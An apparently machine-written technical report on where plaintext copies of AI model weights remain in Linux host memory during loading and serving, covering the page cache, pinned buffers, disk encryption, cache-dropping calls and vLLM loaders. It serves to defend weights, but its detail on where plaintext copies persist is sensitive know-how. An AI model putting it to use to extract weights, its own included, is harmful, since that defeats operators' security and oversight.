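# Where decrypted model weights reside in host memory during loading and serving

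## How model weights get from an encrypted file to a GPU

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training and uses in every later calculation. Anyone who has all of them and knows the model's design can run the model on their own hardware. Companies that want to prevent this encrypt the weight files on disk and the network connections that carry them. A graphics processor (GPU) cannot calculate with encrypted weights, so a program has to decrypt them first. On most servers this happens in host memory, which is the main RAM attached to the CPU and is separate from the GPU's own memory. Any region of memory that holds decrypted weight bytes is a plaintext copy, even if no program still uses it. After loading a model, a server may hold several plaintext copies in addition to the one on the GPU.

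### Why encryption on disk does not cover weights in use

Running a model consists largely of matrix multiplications, which need the actual values of the weights. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), it was not yet usable at the scale and speed that AI models require. The weights therefore had to be fully decrypted to run the model. Disk encryption protects data at rest and network encryption protects data in transit, but neither protects data in use. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* calls the time that data spend decrypted in system memory a "critical exposure window".

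Disk encryption keeps model weights unreadable to someone who steals the drive, but not to someone who is logged in to the running server and has permission to read the files. Linux's fscrypt feature, for example, encrypts chosen directories and decrypts their files as programs read them. Once an administrator has supplied the key, only the ordinary permission checks of the kernel, the core of the operating system, protect those files from other users of the same system, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)*.

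### Pages, caches and pinned memory

Linux divides physical memory (RAM) into pages, usually of 4 KiB each. Each program uses its own range of virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones using tables that the kernel maintains. The Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview* explains that one physical page can appear at several virtual addresses. Eight processes that share one weight file in this way therefore have eight ranges of addresses for it but only one plaintext copy in RAM.

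When a program reads a file, the kernel normally puts the contents in the page cache, a part of RAM, so that it can avoid reading the disk again. Anonymous memory is memory that a program allocates for itself, with no file behind it. When RAM runs short, the kernel can drop an unmodified page from the page cache because the file still has the same bytes. A modified anonymous page may have no other copy, so the kernel must write it to swap, a reserved area on disk, before reusing the RAM.

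A program can also map a file, which makes the file's page-cache pages appear among the program's own virtual addresses. Data enters RAM only when the program touches it, but mapping does not shrink the file. Raschka points out in *Memory-mapped weight loading* that a 20 GB checkpoint is still 20 GB, and that the pages a program touches enter the page cache.

The last kind of memory is pinned memory, also known as page-locked memory, which the kernel keeps at a fixed physical address so that devices can use it safely. A GPU fetches data from host memory by direct memory access (DMA), in which the device moves the bytes and the CPU does no copying. The hardware looks up the physical address only once, at the start of a transfer. If the page were not pinned, the operating system could replace it with a different one partway through, and the device would carry on with the wrong data, according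 to lecture slides from Purdue University. The kernel cannot reclaim pinned pages when RAM runs short, so they stay in place until their user frees them.

### How large a complete copy is

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters (individual weights) times the bytes per parameter. Copes, in *Parameters and memory*, writes the rule in bits:

weights in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

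A model with 8 billion parameters takes 8 × 16 ÷ 8 = 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 8 × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 GB at 4 bits.

Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger because they also store scaling factors, which restore the range of the original numbers. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, stores an 8-bit scale for every 16 values, which adds half a bit per value. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* gives the total as about 4.5 bits per value, so the model above takes 4.5 GB. The reduction from 16 bits is therefore about 3.5-fold rather than fourfold, and NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* gives the same figure.

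Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the largest models had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. One trillion parameters take up 2,000 GB at 16 bits each and about 560 GB at 4.5 bits. At these sizes, a complete plaintext copy may not fit in one server's host memory, so the amount of installed RAM starts to limit which copies can exist.

### One tensor on its way

A tensor is an array of weights, such as one matrix from one layer. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix stored at 16 bits per weight occupies 32 MiB, or 8,192 pages, which is about 0.2% of the 8-billion-parameter model.

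The matrix starts as ciphertext on a disk or in cloud storage. By default on Microsoft's cloud, the server downloads the entire model to a local disk before reading it (Microsoft, 2026).

The first plaintext copy of the weights appears wherever the file is decrypted. If the kernel decrypts the file on reading, as with fscrypt, it puts the plaintext in the page cache and does not also cache the ciphertext. If a separate program decrypts the file, the page cache may hold only the ciphertext. The plaintext goes wherever the program writes it, such as its own anonymous memory or a file on tmpfs, a Linux file system that keeps its files in RAM.

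Next, a loader reads the model file, which is often in the safetensors format. These files have a short header with tensor names and positions, followed by the tensors' raw bytes. The usual loader for this format is also the default in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. According to NVIDIA, it maps the file, creates an empty tensor on the GPU and copies the data across. NVIDIA calls this zero-copy loading, which is fair in that the loader makes no additional copy in anonymous memory, but the matrix's 8,192 pages are still in the page cache.

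Those pages are not pinned, so the GPU cannot safely fetch them. The driver first copies them into a temporary pinned area, called a staging buffer or bounce buffer, and DMA transfers them from there to the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *API synchronization behavior*, the copy command may return once the bytes reach the staging buffer, before the transfer to the GPU finishes. A program can avoid the extra copy by placing the weights in pinned memory itself. *Pinned memory* (ezyang, 2026) reports that this typically gives two to three times the bandwidth over PCIe, the usual link between CPU and GPU.

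Each step here copies the weights without erasing the source. When the last byte arrives, the matrix is in GPU memory and probably still in the page cache, and its last portion may still be in the staging buffer.

A small model can load in under a minute. When NVIDIA loaded Llama 3 8B, a 15 GB file, from a cloud SSD, the safetensors loader took 48 seconds and NVIDIA's own Model Streamer took 14. The streamer reads with many threads at once and sends some tensors to the GPU while it is still reading others, but the weights still pass through host memory. It collects the tensors in a dedicated CPU-side buffer, and Microsoft notes that when it reads directly from cloud storage, it skips the local disk but still uses CPU memory. Because loading times are this short, copies that remain after loading are a greater concern for a defender than the loading itself.

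When a model does not fit on one GPU, tensor parallelism can split each layer's matrices by column or by row across several GPUs, which then combine their partial results. vLLM adapted this method from Megatron-LM, a 2019 system for training large models. With eight GPUs, each would receive a 4 MiB slice of the example matrix. No single GPU then holds the whole model, but the server's host memory still supplies the weights to all eight.

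For models too large for one server, vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling* recommends adding pipeline parallelism, which gives each server a different run of layers. For models from the public repository Hugging Face, the same guide advises operators to download the model to every server or keep it on a file system that all the servers can reach. A host can therefore have access to the complete file even when its GPUs hold only half the layers.

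### Who could read a copy

An ordinary user account normally cannot read the memory of another user's programs. A privileged reader is someone who can get around this restriction because of the rights they have or the data they hold.

Root, the administrator account of the operating system in which the model runs, can in principle reach all the copies described so far: page cache, anonymous memory, pinned buffers and tmpfs files. Often, however, someone with root access can simply open the unlocked weight file, since they can freely take any data whose fscrypt key is in use, according to the Linux kernel documentation. As long as that is possible, clearing a copy from memory adds very little protection. The memory copy adds the most exposure when the file is unavailable to someone with root access because an administrator has removed its key after loading, someone has deleted it, or it is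 on storage they cannot reach.

The administrator of a hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical server, can in principle reach the same kinds of copy in memory as root inside a virtual machine. A virtual machine's RAM is a portion of the host's RAM, and Reshetova and Bilbao write in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that the host traditionally has "unlimited access to guest data". If the virtual machine encrypts its own disk, the hypervisor's administrator finds only ciphertext there, so a plaintext copy in memory exposes weights that the disk does not.

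That holds only once the key is gone. Anyone who can read arbitrary kernel memory can obtain every fscrypt key in use, unless the hardware keeps the keys wrapped. A master key is at most 64 bytes long, while the weights take up 16 GB, so removing the key after loading protects more against such a reader than the key's size would suggest. Confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates, are designed to shut the host out entirely. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the model stays encrypted until the machine has passed a cryptographic check.

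Someone may also obtain a memory dump or a swap device without ever having had access to the running server, such as a support engineer who receives a crash dump or the buyer of a used drive. A dump of the whole machine can include any copy of the weights that existed when it was taken, while a dump of a single process covers at most that process's memory. A swap device holds only what the kernel wrote out, which can include anonymous memory and, where the settings allow it, tmpfs files. Unmodified file pages and pinned pages do not go to swap. A team that worries mainly about discarded drives might therefore prefer to keep its plaintext in the page cache, where the kernel drops unmodified pages without writing them anywhere, though this offers no advantage against an attacker with root access.

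### Share and ending

Two things need to be known about every copy: what share of the model it holds, and what event ends it.

The share of the weights that root can read depends partly on how long it can watch. A staging buffer smaller than the model holds only part of the weights at a time, so a single memory dump would capture only that part. But every weight on this route passes through the buffer during loading, so root could in principle see all of them if it were present throughout. The page cache can hold the complete file at once if there is enough RAM.

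Decrypted copies of the weights in host memory have no fixed lifetime. A page-cache copy can last until the kernel needs the RAM for something else. An anonymous copy lasts until the program frees it or exits, and a pinned buffer lasts until its owner releases it. Even then, the bytes may remain until something overwrites them, because the kernel by default doesn't wipe decrypted file contents when it frees them. How long the weights stay in memory can therefore differ widely between two servers running the same model and software. If other programs compete for RAM, they can push the weight file out of the page cache within the hour, while on a server with RAM to spare and no other work, the file may stay there until the next reboot.

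## What reading a weight file leaves in the page cache

Any program that reads a weight file in the ordinary way also puts a copy of the data it reads in the page cache. This copy is more likely to hold the whole model than any other copy that loading creates by accident.

### How a read fills the cache

When a program reads part of a file, the kernel first looks for the matching page in the cache. If the page is missing, the kernel allocates one, adds it to the cache under that file and reads the data from disk into it, according to lecture slides from Virginia Tech. The kernel then copies the requested bytes into the program's buffer. An ordinary read therefore produces two copies in host memory, one in the page cache and one in the program's own anonymous memory. A program that reuses one small buffer for the whole file holds only a small part of the model in its own memory at any time,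 but the cache keeps growing and reaches about 3.9 million pages for a 16 GB file.

When a program reads a file from start to end, the kernel also fetches the next part in advance (readahead), so the cache can hold weights that no program has requested yet.

These pages stay in memory after the read because the kernel indexes them by the weight file and the position within it, not by the program that read them. Exiting frees the program's own memory, but neither exiting nor closing the file changes the file's contents, so the cached pages are still correct and the next program to read the file can use them. With enough free memory, the kernel keeps a page "for an indefinite period of time", according to O'Reilly's *The Page Cache*. If a model server crashes and restarts a minute later, it will probably load its weights from RAM.

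Writing a file also leaves its contents in the page cache. Normal reads, writes and memory mappings all go through the cache, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Cache*. A server that downloads a model to its encrypted disk can therefore have the plaintext in RAM from the time of the download, before any loader starts.

### Which kinds of encryption leave plaintext in the cache

What the cache holds depends on whether decryption happens below it or above it.

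dm-crypt, the usual tool for encrypting a whole Linux disk or partition, works below. It creates a virtual disk on top of the real one. It encrypts what the file system writes to the virtual disk and decrypts what the file system reads, and an administrator can mount a file system on it as usual, according to cryptsetup's *dm-crypt*. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-crypt* calls this transparent encryption of block devices. The file system and its page cache only ever deal with the decrypted side, so every cached page of a weight file is plaintext. The same follows for drives that encrypt themselves and for cloud disks that the provider encrypts, since the data reaches the server's kernel already decrypted.

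fscrypt is part of the file system itself, currently ext4, F2FS or UBIFS, and it decrypts inside the cache. The file system can read the ciphertext into a page-cache page and decrypt it in place, and it keeps the page locked until it has finished, so that no program sees a half-decrypted page. In the other direction it can't encrypt in place, because the cache has to keep the plaintext. It encrypts into a temporary page instead and writes that to disk. The Linux kernel documentation contrasts this with eCryptfs, an older design that sits on top of another file system and caches both forms of every page. An 8-billion-parameter model that takes 16 GB of cache under fscrypt could take nearly 32 GB under eCryptfs, half of it plaintext.

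Application-level encryption happens above the page cache, so if a program stores the weights in a file encrypted with its own key, the kernel caches the file as ciphertext. This is the only arrangement described here in which a full copy of the file in the page cache does not by itself reveal the weights. If the program writes its decrypted output to an ordinary file, though, the plaintext enters the page cache, and it also reaches the disk unless the disk is encrypted.

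A virtual machine runs its own kernel with its own page cache, so its cache and the physical server's have to be considered separately. If the virtual machine runs dm-crypt on its own disk, its page cache holds plaintext, while any cache the physical server keeps of the file behind the virtual disk holds only ciphertext. If the physical server does the encrypting instead, both caches can hold plaintext. A security review that records only that disk encryption is on misses this difference.

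### Removing the key or closing the volume

For a long time, removing an fscrypt key did not make all its files unreadable at once. According to an older version of the Linux kernel documentation, recently used files stayed accessible until someone unmounted the file system or dropped the kernel's caches. Biggers, who maintains fscrypt, explained why when he proposed a fix. The kernel attaches the working encryption state to each file's inode, its in-memory record of the file, so every file already open to the system stays unlocked if only the master key is deleted. To lock those files, the kernel must also evict their inodes.

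The present removal command wipes the master key from kernel memory, then tries to evict every inode that the key had unlocked, along with its cached pages. It skips files that are still in use, including a weight file that a serving process keeps open or mapped. In that case the command still returns success and only sets a flag reporting busy files. A script that checks for success alone could record the weights as locked while the whole model is still in the page cache. Once the files are closed, the administrator can run the command again to retry evicting them.

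A key can also remain after a user runs the removal command. Under the current version of fscrypt's policies, several users can each add the same key, and an ordinary removal withdraws only the caller's claim. The key itself is removed when the last claim is withdrawn, or when root uses a variant of the command that removes all claims. Neither command works on keys that an administrator added by the old method, through a process's keyring, so those keys still require the workaround of dropping caches.

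With dm-crypt, the administrator has to unmount the file system before closing the encrypted volume under it, and unmounting discards the file system's cached pages. A program that still has a weight file open will normally block the unmount, so the administrator can see that it failed.

Neither method wipes the pages it frees, so parts of the weights may remain in them for a while.

### IBM's measurements of cache size

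*Speeding up Model Loading with fastsafetensors* (Yoshimura, Chiba and colleagues at IBM, 2025) reports how much page cache real models take up. The team wanted to make loading faster, and host memory was one of several resources they measured. They used a virtual server with 1.2 TB of RAM, 80 CPUs and eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs, and stored the models on four NVMe drives. They started a model server, TGIS, with the standard safetensors library and recorded its resource use until it had produced its first 128 tokens.

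Page-cache use matched the size of the model files in each case. Memory that the server's own processes allocated stayed comparatively small.

| Model | GPUs | Weight files and page cache | Share of the 1.2 TB of RAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 | 13 GB | 1% |
| Llama-13B | 1 | 24 GB | 2% |
| Falcon-40B | 2 | 78 GB | 7% |
| Llama-70B | 4 | 128 GB | 11% |
| Bloom-176B | 8 | 328 GB | 27% |

The five models total 571 GB, less than half of the server's RAM. A server like this one could load them one after another and still have a complete plaintext copy of each in the page cache at the end.

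GPU memory and the page cache filled at the same pace, and the host copy of the weights did not shrink as they reached the GPUs. Yoshimura and colleagues regard this as a design fault of the standard library because the server needs the host copy only while it is loading. Their recording shows how large the copy is, but it stops too soon after startup to show how long the copy stays in memory.

They then repeated the runs with fastsafetensors, their own loader, which moves large blocks of a file to the GPU before dividing them into tensors. It cut loading times by a factor of 4.8 to 7.5. With the loader alone, the page cache again grew to the size of the model files. No page-cache copy formed when they turned on GPUDirect Storage (GDS), an NVIDIA feature that lets a drive send data to a GPU without passing it through host memory.

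Switching GDS on changed speed far less than it changed memory use. While loading Llama-70B, the drives delivered up to 26.4 GB per second with GDS and 25.8 GB without. For Bloom, GDS made loading slower because half of the eight GPUs were attached to a different part of the server from the drives. An operator who looks only at loading times might therefore leave GDS off and unknowingly keep a full copy of the weights in RAM. Installing GDS also requires additional kernel modules and a replacement for the NVMe module, which can mean rebooting the server.

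Encryption is a further obstacle because GDS sends bytes from the drive to the GPU without the CPU processing them, while dm-crypt and, by default, fscrypt decrypt on the CPU. Either the GPU would receive ciphertext or the read would have to go back through host memory. The GDS result therefore applies most directly to drives that do their own decryption.

### What evicts cached pages

No timer removes an unmodified page from the cache. The kernel's timers for modified ("dirty") pages only control when it writes their data to disk. After that, the pages stay in the cache, marked clean.

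The kernel usually evicts pages because of memory pressure, broadly starting with those not used recently. Axboe (2024) reported in *Uncached buffered IO*, a set of kernel patches for reading files without leaving them in the cache, that modern drives could fill 1 TB of RAM with cached data in seconds. IBM's four drives, at their combined maximum of 28 GB per second, would need about 43 seconds to read 1.2 TB.

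But a machine that only serves one model reads its weight file at startup and very little afterwards. In IBM's server, loading Bloom left roughly 870 GB for everything else. Unless other work fills most of that, the kernel has no need to reclaim the memory holding the weights. The spare memory that operators buy for reliability can therefore leave the weights exposed for longer.

A container is a group of processes that the kernel isolates from others, and operators commonly give each one a memory limit. Page-cache pages count towards the limit of the container that first brought them into RAM. When a container reaches its limit, the kernel has to reclaim some of its pages, even if the server has plenty of free memory. With a limit of 3 GB, a container that reads a 5 GB weight file can keep at most 3 GB of it cached. Part of the model can still remain in the cache, and a generous limit, set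 so that loading won't fail, does little to reduce that part.

If one container downloads the weights and a second one loads them, the cached pages count against the first container, and the second container's memory limit has no effect on them. Stopping a container does not clear the cache either, because the pages belong to the files, which still exist.

Deleting the weight file removes its copy from the page cache, provided nothing else refers to the file, because the kernel then discards the inode and its cached pages. If the serving process still has the file open or mapped, deletion removes the name from the directory, but the pages remain until the process closes and unmaps the file. The pages also remain if the file has a second name, and a separate copy of the file elsewhere on the disk has its own cached pages. Deletion after loading is attractive for a server that can fetch the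 model again, because it also removes a file that someone with root access could open.

### Asking the kernel to drop the pages

Once the weights are on the GPU, a loader can call `posix_fadvise` with `POSIX_FADV_DONTNEED` to request that the kernel drop all or part of the file from the page cache. Programs that stream large files do this so that their data doesn't push out more useful pages.

The kernel does not have to act on the request. According to Arch Linux's *posix_fadvise(2)*, the call tries to free the cached pages but skips partial pages and dirty pages (those with changes not yet saved to disk). A program that has just written the file should therefore force the data to disk first. The kernel also skips pages that any program has mapped. The standard safetensors loader maps the file, so the call must come after every process has unmapped it. Because a kernel can be built without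 support for this kind of advice, a defender should check the result with `mincore` or `fincore`, which show which pages of a file are still in RAM.

`POSIX_FADV_NOREUSE` sounds similar but is weaker. Since Linux 6.3, it has let the kernel ignore a program's use of the pages when choosing what to evict, so the kernel may evict them sooner once memory runs short. It has no effect on a machine with spare RAM.

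When several processes load one model with tensor parallelism, each reads its slices from the same cached file. The first to finish should not drop the file's pages from the cache while the others are still reading. The others would still get correct weights, but they would have to read them from the disk again.

Root can instead use a kernel setting called `drop_caches` to discard clean cached pages of every file on the machine, whichever program read them. It too leaves dirty and mapped pages in place. In *drop-pagecache*, the patch that introduced the setting, Morton called it a debugging feature for getting consistent results from file-system benchmarks. The Linux kernel's *Documentation for /proc/sys/vm/* advises against using it outside testing and debugging, since the system may need a lot of disk and CPU time to rebuild what it discarded.

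That advice is meant for busy, shared machines. On a server that only runs one model, the weights are most of what is in the cache, so dropping the cache once after startup does little harm. Calling `posix_fadvise` is still better where the loader can do it, because it doesn't need root privileges and leaves other files' cached pages alone. Neither method affects the program's own buffers or prevents the cached copy from existing during loading.

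### Reading without leaving a copy

Direct I/O bypasses the page cache. A program that opens a file with the flag `O_DIRECT` reads the data directly into its own buffer. The buffer still holds plaintext, but the program can keep it small and reuse it. The program must align its requests to the sizes that the file system and drive require. It also loses the kernel's read-ahead, so it has to keep several requests going at once to be fast. A loader that maps its files can't use direct I/O for them, because mappings work through the page cache.

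Direct reads work normally under dm-crypt, which decrypts data below the file system. Under fscrypt, direct I/O works only if the request is aligned to the file system's blocks and the file uses inline encryption, in which the storage hardware (or a software substitute in the kernel's storage layer) decrypts data in transit. Otherwise the kernel falls back to an ordinary read through the page cache, according to the Linux kernel documentation. The program receives no error, so a team could switch its loader to direct I/O, see the model load correctly, and still have a plaintext copy in the page cache.

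Support for direct I/O also varies between file systems. Yoshimura and colleagues could have used it to keep fastsafetensors' reads out of the page cache without GDS, but they left it off because it did not work on tmpfs, which they also wanted their loader to support.

Since version 6.14, Linux has supported `RWF_DONTCACHE`, a flag that came out of Axboe's patches. With this flag, the kernel reads through the page cache as usual, copies the data to the program and then removes the pages it had to add. Because the data still passes through the cache, fscrypt can still decrypt it there. The flag applies to individual read and write calls, so a loader that maps files can't use it without code changes.

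Arch Linux's *readv(2)* describes the flag as a best-effort hint with no guarantee about the state of the cache afterwards. The kernel also leaves in place any pages that were cached before the read. If the server downloaded the model earlier with ordinary writes, the whole file may already be in the cache, and it will stay there even if the loader sets the flag on every read. To avoid this, the downloader has to use the flag too, or someone has to drop the cached file before loading starts.

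Each file system must support the flag itself. Axboe's series covered the general read path that ext4 uses, with further patches for XFS and btrfs. Han's *f2fs* proposed a one-line change that enables the flag for reading on F2FS. On a file system without support, the call fails with an error, which is better for a defender than the silent fallback of direct I/O on fscrypt files.

The flag's effect on speed depends heavily on how the program reads. Axboe measured an improvement of about 65% over normal cached reads, in tests where the kernel otherwise had to keep reclaiming memory. *Read performance regression when using RWF_DONTCACHE* (He, 2026) reports a slowdown for small reads on Linux 7.0. Reading a 5 GB file in 4 KB pieces took 35 seconds with the flag and 3.4 seconds without it. With 128 KB pieces, the flagged reads were about 10% faster than normal ones. The report tentatively attributes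 the slowdown to the kernel discarding read-ahead pages before the program reached them, which would explain why small reads are affected so much. Weight loaders mostly read in large blocks, so they should be able to avoid the slowdown.

Both of He's runs, one of them inside a container-style group with a 3 GB limit, showed the same pattern. In the limited group, he confirmed from the kernel's statistics that the file cache stayed very small. This is direct evidence that the flag limits caching of file data, at least for a file that was not already in the cache.

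In the discussion of Axboe's *Uncached buffered IO*, the kernel developer Andrew Morton objected that programs could already avoid leaving a file in the cache by reading it in chunks and dropping each chunk afterwards. Axboe agreed in principle but replied that this meant extra work for the system. Morton's method remains available on servers with kernels older than 6.14. It also limits how much of the file is cached at once during loading, which a single request to drop the file at the end does not do.

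### Programmable caching and the cost of a cold start

In *Accelerating Model Loading in LLM Inference by Programmable Page Cache*, Liu, Li and colleagues at Huawei (2026) present PPC, a system that lets users supply their own rules for what the kernel fetches into the page cache and what it evicts, without changing the programs that read the files. They also built MAIO, a set of PPC rules for model loading that uses a template of how a model's files are read to decide what to fetch early and what to evict. MAIO reduced loading time by up to 79% compared with existing optimisations.

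PPC matters more than MAIO for protecting weights, because a PPC rule could evict each stretch of a weight file soon after the loader has used it. This would have much the same effect as `RWF_DONTCACHE` without changes to the loader. MAIO's rules are designed for speed, which can mean keeping weights in RAM to make the next start faster. Li submitted a MAIO utility to the kernel of openEuler, a Linux distribution, in March 2026 (Li, 2026, *tools*), so operators of other distributions can't assume that they have it.

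With any of these methods, the next start has to read the weights from storage if they are not in the cache. How long that takes depends on the drives and the loader. At the full 28 GB per second of IBM's drives, reading Bloom's 328 GB would take about 12 seconds. The standard safetensors library reached at most 5 GB per second on the same drives, so it would take more than a minute. NVIDIA's streamer loaded a 15 GB model from a cloud SSD in 14 seconds, and at that rate Bloom would take about five minutes.

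Yoshimura and colleagues tested how much faster models load when their files are already in RAM by comparing loading from tmpfs with loading from the four drives using GDS. The smallest model loaded noticeably faster from tmpfs. Larger models spread over several GPUs gained little, because the 32 GB per second link between the host and each GPU limited loading speed. With drives and a loader of that quality, an operator loses very little loading speed by emptying the cache.

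The case for keeping the cached copy is strongest where servers start and stop all day to follow demand. Liu and colleagues measured up to 36% higher throughput from better caching in that setting, and an operator who drops the weights from the cache after each load may forgo some gains of this kind. If a server loads one model and runs it for weeks, dropping the cached copy slows only its restarts, while keeping it would leave the copy in memory the whole time.

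## Memory-mapped safetensors files and other ways of loading

The standard loaders for large models map the weight file instead of copying it into a separate buffer, so the program uses the page-cache copy directly. This usually creates fewer plaintext copies than ordinary reading, but it can also keep the cached pages mapped into the serving process for as long as that process runs.

### The safetensors format

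Hugging Face designed safetensors to replace pickle, Python's general format for saved objects, because opening a pickle file can run arbitrary code. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) calls safetensors the de facto standard format for weights.

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* specifies the layout. The first 8 bytes hold a whole number N, the length of the header. The next N bytes are the header itself, a table in JSON (a common text format for structured data) that lists each tensor's name, data type, shape and two offsets, BEGIN and END. The raw bytes of all the tensors fill the rest of the file. The offsets count from the start of those raw bytes, so for any tensor:

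position in the file = 8 + N + BEGIN

size in bytes = END − BEGIN

If the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix from the earlier example comes first, its BEGIN is 0 and its END is 33,554,432, or 32 MiB.

A safetensors file stores each tensor's raw bytes in the same layout the tensor has in a program's memory, row after row with no gaps. A program can therefore use a mapped tensor in place, without unpacking or rearranging it. The format also forbids tensors from overlapping in the file, so loading them as stored never takes more memory than the size of the file.

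Mapping requires the layout of the weights on disk to match their layout in memory, as the early history of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models, shows. Justine (2023), one of its contributors, reports that the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model came in eight files, with individual tensors split across them by row or by column. The old loader put the pieces together as it read them. Mapping could not do this, because a mapping has to start at a multiple of 4,096 bytes and the pieces were much smaller than that. The developers had to write a converter that merged the eight files into a single 38 GB file, with each tensor whole. llama.cpp then needed half as much memory as before, because it no longer kept its own copy of the weights in addition to the cached one.

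### A mapped load, step by step

When a loader maps a file, the kernel reserves a range of virtual addresses as long as the file and records which file the range maps to. This step does not load any weights into memory. The loader then reads the header to locate each tensor and begins reading the tensors.

The first time the program touches a page of the mapping, the processor finds no physical page for that address and triggers a page fault, which transfers control to the kernel. As with an ordinary read, the kernel finds the page in the page cache or reads it in. It then enters the page's physical address in the process's page tables, and the program can read the page like any other memory. Common loading code builds one tensor object at a time in host memory and copies it to the GPU before starting the next, as Yoshimura and colleagues describe. With a mapped file, the tensor object points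 to the cached pages.

Under tensor parallelism, each GPU's process needs only a slice of each matrix, and safetensors lets it request just that slice (Hugging Face's *Safetensors* gives an example). The number of pages touched depends on whether the matrix is divided by rows or by columns. Each row of the example matrix takes 8,192 bytes, or two pages. If eight GPUs divide the matrix by rows, each process reads 512 whole rows, a contiguous 4 MiB that spans about 1,024 pages. If they divide it by columns, each process needs 1,024 bytes from every row, so it touches about 4,096 pages, half of the matrix, to get the same 4 MiB.

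Either way, the eight processes together touch every page, so lazy loading does not keep much of a model out of RAM for long. Justine saw no benefit in giving the kernel hints about access patterns, because a model of this kind needs every page as soon as its weights are loaded. The exception is a server that runs only some of the layers, which can leave the other layers' pages untouched, apart from whatever the kernel reads ahead.

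Mapped loading can be very slow when the files are on remote storage. NVIDIA's *fast model loading* describes a 554 GiB model split across 16 GPUs that took about 76 minutes to load. vLLM's default loader copies tensors out largely in a single stream, with small requests that spend most of their time waiting for storage. Two changes to the setup cut the time to about 5 minutes. Without such changes, a slow load can leave decrypted weights exposed in host memory for a long time before serving begins.

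### Why eight processes share one copy

When a second process accesses a page that the first has already loaded into memory, the kernel only adds an entry for the same physical page to the second process's page tables. This works for any number of processes that map the same file and run on the same kernel.

AWS's *Checkpoint Loading Framework Capability* describes this for Llama 3.1 405B, whose files take up about 750 GB. AWS split the model 64 ways on a server with AWS accelerators, and each process read only its slices through the page cache. The processes themselves used very little memory. If each of the 64 processes had loaded the full checkpoint before choosing its share, together they would have needed 48 TB.

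AWS also tried a second design, in which the processes write the weights into shared memory and then read their slices from there. The weights still passed through the page cache, so a server using this design can hold two complete plaintext copies, about 1.5 TB for this model, until the program removes the shared area. This design was also slower, taking 100 seconds from an empty cache compared with 85 seconds for the page-cache design.

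In the same tests, the page-cache design started in 61 seconds when the weights were already in RAM, compared with 85 seconds when they were not. For the smaller GPT-OSS 120B, also split 64 ways, caching the weights made no measurable difference. Both starts took 12 seconds, because initialising the accelerators took longer than reading the weights.

### Operations that create a private copy

Processes share the memory only while they use the bytes exactly as they are in the file. If a process converts the bytes to another form, any result it keeps on the host normally goes in anonymous memory.

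Type conversion is the simplest case. Converting the 32 MiB example matrix from 16 to 32 bits per weight on the CPU creates a new 64 MiB tensor. Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, creates a smaller one, about 9 MiB at 4.5 bits per weight. The quantized tensor is also a plaintext copy, since the model can run on it. If the program moves the matrix to the GPU before converting or quantizing it, the new tensor is in GPU memory. When vLLM quantizes a model during startup, it typically does so as the weights load, according to vLLM's *model loader*, so it doesn't need to hold the whole unquantized model first.

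The bytes of a column slice are scattered through the file. PyTorch, the library most of these programs run on, normally copies them into a contiguous block in host memory before an ordinary transfer to the GPU. For the example matrix, each process creates a 4 MiB block. Each block is short-lived, but a large share of the model passes through such blocks during a full load.

Some code also reads more of a tensor than it needs. Safetensors' slice objects don't support operations such as transposing, so vLLM has a helper function that fetches the entire tensor when a model requires one of them. A vLLM commit shown on SemanticDiff describes a broader problem under tensor parallelism, where each process read the full tensor and then discarded everything outside its own slice. The commit would delay the read until the required slice has been determined. With mapped files, the extra reading mostly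 slows loading rather than using more memory, because all the processes share the cached pages.

Writing to a mapped tensor can also create a copy. On Linux, a write to a shared mapping changes the cached file, while a write to a private mapping makes the kernel copy the affected page first and then changes the copy. Changes in a private mapping reach neither the file nor any other process, according to the Linux manual page that CS50 hosts. PyTorch uses private mappings by default when it maps its own checkpoint files. Even in a private mapping, several processes can share physical pages as long as they only read them, as a contributor to *Why PyTorch used so many CPU RAM?* points out. Changing a single weight copies one 4 KiB page, while scaling the whole example matrix in place copies all 32 MiB. If eight processes each scale the matrix, the server holds eight modified copies and the original.

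Like other anonymous memory, all these copies can go to swap.

### What ends a mapping

A mapping lasts until the process unmaps the file or exits, even if the file is closed earlier. PyTorch unmaps the file when the last object that refers to the mapped data is destroyed.

The safetensors library gives PyTorch the file as a single block of storage, and every CPU tensor from that file refers to the block. One forgotten tensor therefore keeps the whole file mapped, even if the tensor is only an 8 KiB vector of 4,096 weights in a file of several gigabytes. While that tensor exists, a request to drop the file from the page cache skips every page the process has touched, and removing the file's fscrypt key leaves the file unlocked. Large models usually come in several files (shards), so a leftover tensor affects only its own shard.

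Users sometimes notice a surviving mapping by accident. In *Saving pretrained to same directory as load*, a user of Hugging Face libraries found that a loaded model seemed to stay tied to its original folder. The user had to save the model elsewhere and reload it before saving it back. A surviving mapping would explain this, although the discussion did not establish the cause. An operator can check for one directly, because Linux lists the files each process maps.

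In a normal GPU load, a shard's mapping should end soon after its last tensor reaches the GPU, because the GPU tensors have their own memory and don't refer to the file. At the end of loading, vLLM also runs Python's garbage collector, which removes objects kept alive only by references to each other.

When a process unmaps a file, the kernel deletes the entries in the process's page tables but leaves the file's pages in the page cache. A later request to drop those pages can now succeed.

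### vLLM's loading strategies

vLLM has a setting for how it reads safetensors files, which vLLM's configuration reference documents. The options differ mainly in what they add to the cached copy.

| Strategy | In the page cache | In anonymous memory | What frees the anonymous part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy (also the default on local disks) | Every page that a process touches, normally the whole model | Short-lived copies of single tensors or slices | The end of each tensor's transfer |
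| Eager | Every file in full | At least one whole file per process | The loader moving on to the next file, or finishing |
| Prefetch | Every file in full, often before the loader needs it | As for lazy, plus one small read buffer per prefetch thread | As for lazy; the read buffers go when prefetching ends |
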